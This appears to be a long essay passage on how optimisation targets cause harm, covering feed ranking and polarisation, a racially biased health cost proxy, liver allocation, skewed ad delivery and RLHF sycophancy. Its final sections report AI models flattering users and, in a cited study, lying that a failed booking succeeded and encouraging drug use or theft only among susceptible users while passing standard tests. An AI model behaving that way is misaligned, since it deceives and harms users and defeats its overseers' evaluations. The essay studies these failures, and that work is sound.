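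The best-known evidence that ranking has little effect on attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Some critics had suggested returning to chronological feeds to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users such a feed, those users engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Researchers also found no effect on attitudes in related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

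If these results hold in general, ranking may do little to polarise users, so there may be little harm to classify, whichever view one takes. Stroud and Tucker, the academics who led the project, were more cautious. In the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, they said that the algorithm strongly shapes people's experience of a platform, but that changing it for a few months probably won't change their politics. They did not know why. The experiments may have been too short, for example, or the platforms may already have influenced users' politics.

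Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed in early November 2020, while the experiment was under way. Courthouse News reported their estimate that the changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The group on the normal algorithm therefore saw less misinformation than usual for a time. Suppose the usual feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts, the chronological feed 90 and the emergency feed 76. A study run during the emergency would find that the algorithm showed fewer untrustworthy posts than a chronological feed, when normally it showed more.

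This criticism weakens the study's conclusions about what people saw more than those about their attitudes. The two groups' feeds still differed considerably in political content, and their attitudes didn't change. But a comparison with an emergency algorithm can't establish that the ordinary one has no effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation for the Meta results. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

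Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on a combined index. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

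The difference may come from which accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. They would keep seeing those accounts after returning to a chronological feed. If Facebook works similarly, switching the algorithm off in an experiment may not reverse the effect it has already had. This would also help explain why people who deactivated Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, since that cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm.

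The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. A move towards conservative opinions is also not in itself a harm. But the study shows that an algorithm can change political opinions.

For the fault view, this means that correcting an objective may not undo its earlier effects. It also supports the system view, because the lasting effect depends on users' own decisions to follow accounts that the algorithm showed them. Supporting the design-choice view would require evidence about what X's managers knew or wanted, which an experiment on users can't provide. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so ranking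 for engagement could have produced the pattern without anyone at X seeking it.

### Whether the pattern appears without ranking

People might fill their feeds with hostile partisans even without a ranking algorithm. On YouTube, for example, research found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas early critics had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

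*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this idea with a simulated platform. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 500 users whose profiles came from a survey of American voters. The users could post about news stories, repost other users' posts and follow one another. Each of the five runs lasted 10,000 steps.

The simulated users mostly followed people from their own party. The average was −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (every link stays within a group) to +1 (every link crosses between groups), so only about 8% of links crossed party lines. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and in one of the five runs it was almost zero.

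Larooij and Törnberg concluded that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement. Their basic simulation doesn't quite support this, because it included a simple form of engagement ranking. Half of each user's timeline consisted of posts from accounts the user did not follow, and the software favoured posts with many reposts.

One of their six proposed remedies is a better test because it showed those posts in chronological order. The parties remained just as separate, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. But attention became much more equal, with the most popular user averaging 56 followers instead of 203. Engagement ranking therefore caused much of the inequality in the simulation, while the political separation seems to have come from users' choices. None of the other remedies solved all three problems. Showing users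 more posts from the other party made almost no difference because they kept engaging with their own side.

It's uncertain how well this applies to people. A language model given the profile of a strong Republican may act out a stereotype and avoid Democrats more consistently than a real Republican would. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the danger of bias, and they titled their later review of the method *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026). The objection also appears in the title of another paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026).

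Two findings give the method some support. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users, and its estimate of the effect of adding news to feeds was in the same direction as the result of a comparable experiment on people. Getting the direction right is useful for choosing which remedies to try, but it is much weaker support for a claim about what causes polarisation on real platforms.

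I think the simulation shows that ranking need not be the only cause, which gives the system view some support. It can't show that ranking has no effect, and studies of real feeds suggest that it does have one. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same people, who followed the same accounts, and the engagement-ranked feed was more hostile. Narayanan argues that "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity" are both incomplete explanations, because the effect comes from users and the algorithm together. If so, a platform could still reduce the harm by changing the ranking.

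### What other objectives achieve and cost

One alternative to ranking for engagement is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that participant had rated. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's own ranking produced.

The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either group. A more accurate measure of each user's wishes could therefore leave people happier with their feeds but more isolated from their opponents. For the fault view, this again raises the question of whose wishes the specification should serve.

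A modified version of the ranking worked better. It broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of those without hostility to political opponents, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But it had only twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of them for engagement. With millions of posts available, a ranking by stated preference might find polite posts by opponents that users would be happy to read.

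*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the platforms' own rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study recruited 9,386 American adults and used a browser extension to change their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One alternative promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value, or recommended posts that challenged political stereotypes. A control group kept the platforms' rankings.

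Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer. This is small, but the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Only two rankings had statistically significant effects individually. One added news, and the other both promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage.

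Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. If ten independent outcomes had no real effects, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold for significance. The polarisation result is more believable than that calculation suggests, because all five estimates pointed in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

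The new rankings also made participants' reported experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the ones that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the new material may have displaced posts they valued. The ranking that demoted outrage did not significantly worsen people's experience, so it looks like the best of the five on these measures.

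Time on the platforms changed very little, falling by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rising by 19 on X. The direction of the change affects how to classify the harm. On these figures, Facebook would have had to give up a little engagement to reduce harm, so keeping its ranking could have been a deliberate choice. X could have had less harm and more engagement, so its ranking looks more like a mistake than a trade-off. The results don't show what either company had decided, because the extension only worked on desktop computers and neither company necessarily knew what the experiment would find.

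These experiments may also understate what a platform could achieve by changing its ranking for everyone. When only a few thousand people get a calmer feed, politicians and publishers still write for the millions who don't. If everyone had got it, the Polish party might have gone back to posting more positive messages. Company trials have the same weakness. They compare users with and without a new feature as though each person's behaviour were independent, so they can't detect a harm that reaches both groups. A company could therefore test each change to its feed carefully and still miss damage to political debate.

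Facebook once measured a conflict between better content and engagement. It surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and by early 2021 it had trained software to recognise the bad ones so it could demote them. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. According to Narayanan, Facebook then released a weaker version. By then the company knew that the stronger version would remove more of the content its users had called harmful, so leaving that content up was a design choice.

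## Whether correcting a proxy removes unfair allocation

Experiments on feeds have to measure people's attitudes, which change slowly and for many reasons. Unfair effects are easier to test in a system that allocates something countable, such as places in a care programme. Researchers can see who received a place, change what the system predicts, and count again. If the unfairness disappears, the specification probably caused it.

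### How an accurate prediction of cost hid need

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. They had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. Cost was the label, the quantity the tool learned to predict, and served as a proxy for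 need. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

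By its own measure, however, the tool was accurate. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, the hospital's data looked roughly like this:

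average C at a given R: Black patients ≈ White patients

average H at a given R: Black patients > White patients

Both can be true because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition adds $1,800 to anyone's annual costs, and Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients at every level of illness. A White patient with four conditions then costs $7,200, and so does a Black patient with five. A tool that predicts cost accurately gives them the same score, and raising the sicker patient's score would make its predictions worse.

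All of these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare may keep poorer patients from seeking treatment, and that discrimination and mistrust also play a part. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

An engineer worried about bias could therefore have compared predicted with actual costs for each group and found almost nothing wrong. Something like this may have happened, since according to Kroll and colleagues, the tool's developers were concerned about bias but did not realise their proxy was hiding it.

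### What changing the label achieved

To test the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new tools on two-thirds of the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They used the remaining third to see which patients each tool would put in the top 3%.

| What the tool predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
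|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is partly meant to save money. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. So even a hospital that wanted only to save money might have done better to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost.

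The study's abstract gives a larger increase in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers started with the commercial tool's selections and replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the tool was trying to predict, which no real tool could know in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what relabelling can achieve.

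Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

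This is the clearest support so far for the view that a wrong specification is a fault. One change to what the tool predicted removed most of the disparity, while the patients and hospitals stayed the same. The change didn't address the remaining disparity or the reasons Black patients received less care. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and if it relies on diagnoses, people who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are.

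The choice of inputs also matters, because adding data can make the selection worse when the proxy is poor. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this choice using the same case. Suppose a tool that predicts cost is also given each patient's distance from a clinic. People who live far away may use less care, so including distance would improve the cost predictions but lower the scores of sick people in remote places.

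### What followed the health study

In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the manufacturer on better measures of health for a future version of the tool. They hoped other companies would follow, because predicting cost was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The 84% reduction came from a test on the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't show how many hospitals adopted a new label or how many patients received more care.

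In 2020 the US Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023). One formula of concern estimated kidney function with an adjustment which implied that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. Anyone reading that formula could see the adjustment, but the cost tool's list of inputs would have shown nothing similar because its developers had deliberately left race out.

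In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services went further, with a rule for health organisations that receive federal money. The rule required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The cost tool used age and sex, so such a rule would have drawn attention to it. But someone would still have had to compare patients' health at equal scores to find the racial gap.

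### A five-year horizon for liver transplants

A specification can also measure the right thing over too short a period. Since 2018, the UK's transplant service has offered many donated livers according to a "transplant benefit score". The score estimates how much time a transplant would add to a patient's life over the next five years. Attia and colleagues argued in 2023 that the score disadvantaged younger patients and some patients with cancer.

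Survival is much closer to what patients care about than cost is, but a five-year limit leaves out any years lived after that. Suppose a younger patient would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live 1 year without and 8 with.

| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 4 years | Older patient |
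| 10 | 7 years | 7 years | Tie |
| 20 | 17 years | 7 years | Younger patient |

Even if the score predicted survival perfectly, the liver could still go to the patient who would gain 7 years instead of the one who would gain 27. Extending the time horizon would change the result without changing the label.

It is less clear that a longer forecast would be a correction. Doctors have less evidence about survival over 20 years, especially with current treatments, so it would probably be less accurate. Some people would also say that the older patient has the stronger claim, because that patient will die within a year if someone else gets the liver. The limit could therefore be a mistake, a response to poor data, or a deliberate preference for urgent cases. The survival figures can't show which it was, but records of how the transplant service chose the limit might.

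The horizon explains the complaint about age better than the one about cancer. If the score overestimated how long some people with cancer would live without a transplant, counting more years might not correct the error. That error could be a malfunction, depending on how accurate the specification required the predictions to be.

### Why fewer women saw a job advertisement

Advertising can give people unequal opportunities even when the specification has no obviously wrong label. Each time Facebook has an ad space to fill, it holds an auction whose result depends on how much advertisers will pay and how likely the user is to respond.

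Lambrecht and Tucker (2019, *Algorithmic Bias?*) ran a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. They ran it in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, even though women who saw it were more likely to click on it (0.167%, against 0.131% for men).

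Women's higher click rate makes it unlikely that the gap arose because the software had learned they weren't interested. Women didn't use Facebook less than men, and differences between countries in women's education and employment did not explain the gap. But women cost more to reach. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. Data from an online retailer suggest why advertisers would pay more, since women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men who did to put something in their baskets.

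Suppose the careers website offers 20 cents for a click from anyone, while a shop offers 25 cents for a click from a woman and 15 cents for a click from a man. If both advertisements are equally likely to attract a click, the shop wins every auction for a woman and the careers website wins every auction for a man. The website wanted to reach everyone and the shop only wanted customers, so neither meant to keep women from learning about jobs. If the shop left, another with similar customers would have the same reason to outbid the website for women.

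Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the code would not have helped a regulator predict this result, because it would have shown only that the software tried to keep advertisers' costs down. The regulator would also have needed to know what other advertisers were bidding. The researchers tried to run separate campaigns for men and women to correct the imbalance, but Facebook refused because its rules for complying with anti-discrimination law did not allow job ads aimed at only one sex.

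Men also saw the advertisement more often on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter. But on Instagram men were more likely to click, so price may not have been the only cause there. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see how any of these companies ran their auctions, and they call their evidence about other bidders "suggestive rather than conclusive".

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the explanation by running identical Facebook advertisements with different daily budgets. Men made up over 55% of the people reached with very low budgets, but under 45% with high budgets. One would expect this if women cost more to reach, because an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the expensive auctions.

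But price was only part of the explanation. When the researchers advertised different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, the advertisements faced the same competition but still reached very different people. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs.

To test whether Facebook was responding to who clicked, the researchers took pictures likely to appeal mainly to men or mainly to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square. When they aimed these advertisements at all American adults, the "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

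The job advertisements therefore support more than one view. The effect of price depends on other advertisers, none of whom could do much about it alone, so it is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The effect of predicted interest comes from an objective Facebook set for its own software, so it could be a fault in the specification. Both price and predicted interest may have affected the careers advertisement. Women had a higher click rate, but Lambrecht and Tucker could not see Facebook's predictions, so the software may still have wrongly predicted that women would be less interested.

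Ali and colleagues suggested that platforms could stop using these predictions for some advertisements and show them to a random sample of the target audience. If the platform still held auctions, the difference in price would remain. If it ignored prices as well, it would remove both causes but might lose revenue. They also suggested putting job, housing and credit offers in a separate listing that users could search.

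### What the Meta settlement changed

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that its software for delivering housing advertisements relied partly on traits such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, and stopped letting housing advertisers use a tool that found users similar to people they had already identified.

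Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System, which narrows the difference between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who see it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets out the targets the two sides agreed in January 2023, which covered the vast majority of housing advertisements. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the difference to 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of those advertisements, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0%. Roughly, if half the eligible users were women, women should make up at least 40% of those who saw the advertisement. An outside reviewer would check the results, and the court would oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026.

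Meta volunteered to apply the system to job and credit advertisements too. Ebadolahi (2025) explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system covers only advertisements that advertisers themselves identify as for housing, jobs or credit.

The settlement added a requirement to Meta's specification, which the company could meet whether an imbalance came from prices or from its own predictions. Like the council on Mill Lane, Meta could therefore reduce a harm that others partly caused, even though the settlement did not make women cheaper to reach or stop shops from bidding for them.

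However, the new requirement is itself a proxy for access to housing. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advertisement, and at first it reaches 650 men and 350 women. If the new system changes the audience to 300 of each, the difference disappears, but 50 fewer women see the advertisement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (2025) found that the settlement's terms allowed this. The terms also used the number of times an advertisement was seen instead of the number of people who saw it, so Meta could have improved the figures by showing it repeatedly to the same women. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, women who saw the advertisement were already more likely than men to see it more than once.

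In the evaluation's experiments with real advertisements, the system reduced the differences it targeted, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a fixed budget would reach fewer people. The settlement may therefore have made the audience more balanced without giving many more women a chance to see the advertisement.

Ebadolahi recommends asking users which opportunities they want to hear about, instead of letting the platform guess what is relevant to them. This would correct mistaken predictions of interest, but a woman who asked to hear about engineering jobs could still miss them if shops outbid employers to show her ads.

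### Judging an earlier fault by a later fix

Once researchers had found the problem in the health tool, replacing one label corrected most of it. A fault that is easy to correct can still be hard to find, as when a programmer spends a week looking for a missing comma, so the simple correction doesn't mean that the manufacturer should have seen the problem from the start.

Some evidence suggests that the manufacturer could have found the problem. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the United States spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. The tool's inputs included diagnoses, so the manufacturer could have compared diagnosis counts for patients with equal scores. It later checked the result on its own data, which suggests that it did not lack the data to do so earlier.

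The tool passed the standard tests, which compared predicted cost with actual cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label reasonable, given that the programme was partly meant to reduce spending. They had unusual access to the tool's inputs, objective and results, as well as patients' health records. Without such access, other researchers outside the company could have suspected the problem but not shown where it came from.

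A newer technique might catch such a problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a measure, AEq, that compares groups' data under different labels. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on AEq when the label was total cost, but not significantly when it was chronic conditions. A developer could use the measure to choose a label before releasing a tool. But the researchers tested it on a well-known case, with a better label already available for comparison, so the result doesn't show what a developer would have noticed in 2013.

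I think the evidence supports calling the cost label a fault that good validation could have found. It doesn't show that the manufacturer knew about the harm and accepted it before 2019, when the manufacturer confirmed the result. If a company or hospital kept the old label after learning how it affected Black patients, and could have used a better one, the harm from then on would be a design choice.

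Before 2019, researchers had suggested that ad delivery software might skew audiences, but had not shown that it did so on real platforms. When the US housing department brought its own case against Facebook in March 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that the delivery system played a part in discrimination. The following month, Ali and colleagues published experiments that found skewed delivery. After that, the effect is hard to describe as unforeseen, although their results covered only their own advertisements.

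Meta had built its new system by January 2023, about six months after the settlement, which suggests that it could have reduced the problem earlier. That doesn't show what managers thought in the three years before the settlement. They may have disputed the findings, struggled to agree on a measure of fairness, or decided that a remedy would cost advertisers too much. Only the last would clearly mean that they chose to accept the harm, though three years is a long time to leave the problem unresolved.

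A more recent European case raises the same issue. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, says the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta discriminated by sex when it showed users job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had earlier advertised real vacancies on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook still showed them selectively to men or women. If Meta's managers knew about this pattern and chose not to use an available remedy in the Netherlands, the imbalance there would be a design choice.

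## Chat assistants trained on user approval and what testing could foresee

Chat assistants give a better test of foresight than job advertising on Meta, because outsiders cannot easily tell what Meta's managers expected before researchers showed that the advertisements reached skewed audiences. Researchers had been writing about sycophancy, the tendency of chat assistants to flatter users and agree with them, for several years when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that produced it on a large scale. OpenAI then explained in some detail what it had tested before the release and what it had missed.

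The side effect of training on user approval is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. A sycophantic assistant may accept a mistaken sum, praise a hopeless business plan, or tell someone who has treated a friend badly that they did the right thing.

### How a reward for approval favours flattery

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, and then on examples of good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called a reward, and much of it can come from people's opinions. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. A company can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give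 in their own chats.

User approval is a biased proxy for the quality of an answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. All five assistants in the study were sycophantic.

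Training can turn a small bias of this kind into a large one, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In their idealised model of training,

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × reward).

Here β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose that before this stage the model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 55% of comparisons. The usual way of converting comparisons into rewards then gives agreement an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

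| Training pressure (β) | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters are almost evenly divided in every row. If 55% of them had preferred the correction instead, a β of 20 would have reduced agreement to below 1%.

To test whether public reward models favour agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The models gave agreeing replies the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. The reward therefore favoured correction on most questions, but training could still amplify agreement on the many exceptions.

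*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three collections of human ratings, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. People reward flattery only on some subjects, so a developer would have to find out which ones.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that a reward that favours wrong answers is a specification failure if it is supposed to track correctness, as when a program must pass a set of tests. But a reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer. If people prefer agreement, a reward model that scores agreement highly is accurate, much as the health tool was accurate about cost.

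They suspect the bias is worse when users rate their own chats, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to approve of an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up data comes from users rating their own chats.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on preferences, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. More ratings with the same bias would not help, but a developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would bring agreement back to 20%. To apply it, the developer would need software that recognises even implied agreement, and would need to know which beliefs are false. The proposal remains theoretical,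 although earlier work found that a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

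Before release, OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions and chose to launch it.

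The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the update had, by OpenAI's own description, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

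OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects". In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, giving more weight to expert testers, and letting some volunteers try new versions early.

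Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the new version HH. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to the article, this happened before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

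### The requirements that the update met and broke

Whether the update met its specification depends on which of OpenAI's requirements counts.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Combined reward in training | Nothing suggests that training failed to raise it |
| Offline evaluations | Generally good |
| A/B test | Users liked the update |
| Expert testing | Some testers thought it slightly off |
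| Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave | Broken, because the document discourages sycophancy |

The update worked when judged by its objective and its measured tests, with flattery as a side effect, but it malfunctioned when judged by the Model Spec. Suppose the delivery firm's contract had said "avoid streets beside schools", but nobody had built this into the software or checked for it. The vans would still have used Mill Lane, but the injury would now count as the result of a malfunction. A company can therefore move a harm from one category to the other by adding a sentence to a document, without changing the system. Anyone recording such an incident needs to state which requirement they judged the system by.

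In practice, OpenAI decided whether to release the update based on the quantitative tests. Expert testers, as part of their work, were the main check on whether the model's behaviour fitted the Model Spec, but OpenAI overruled their doubts.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI had added thumbs-up data to training and then used thumbs-up data, among other measures, to judge the result. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well in both training and the test. Social media companies have the same problem when they judge a feed ranked for engagement by how much engagement it produces.

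### What models learn from user feedback

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that this kind of training could produce harmful behaviour. The researchers took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking system failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

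In simulated therapy sessions, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit theft, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. When only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The other users gave bad advice a thumbs-down, so the model earned the most approval by treating the two groups differently.

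Ordinary tests often missed the harmful behaviour. The trained models frequently scored no worse on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but barely changed the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant began to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

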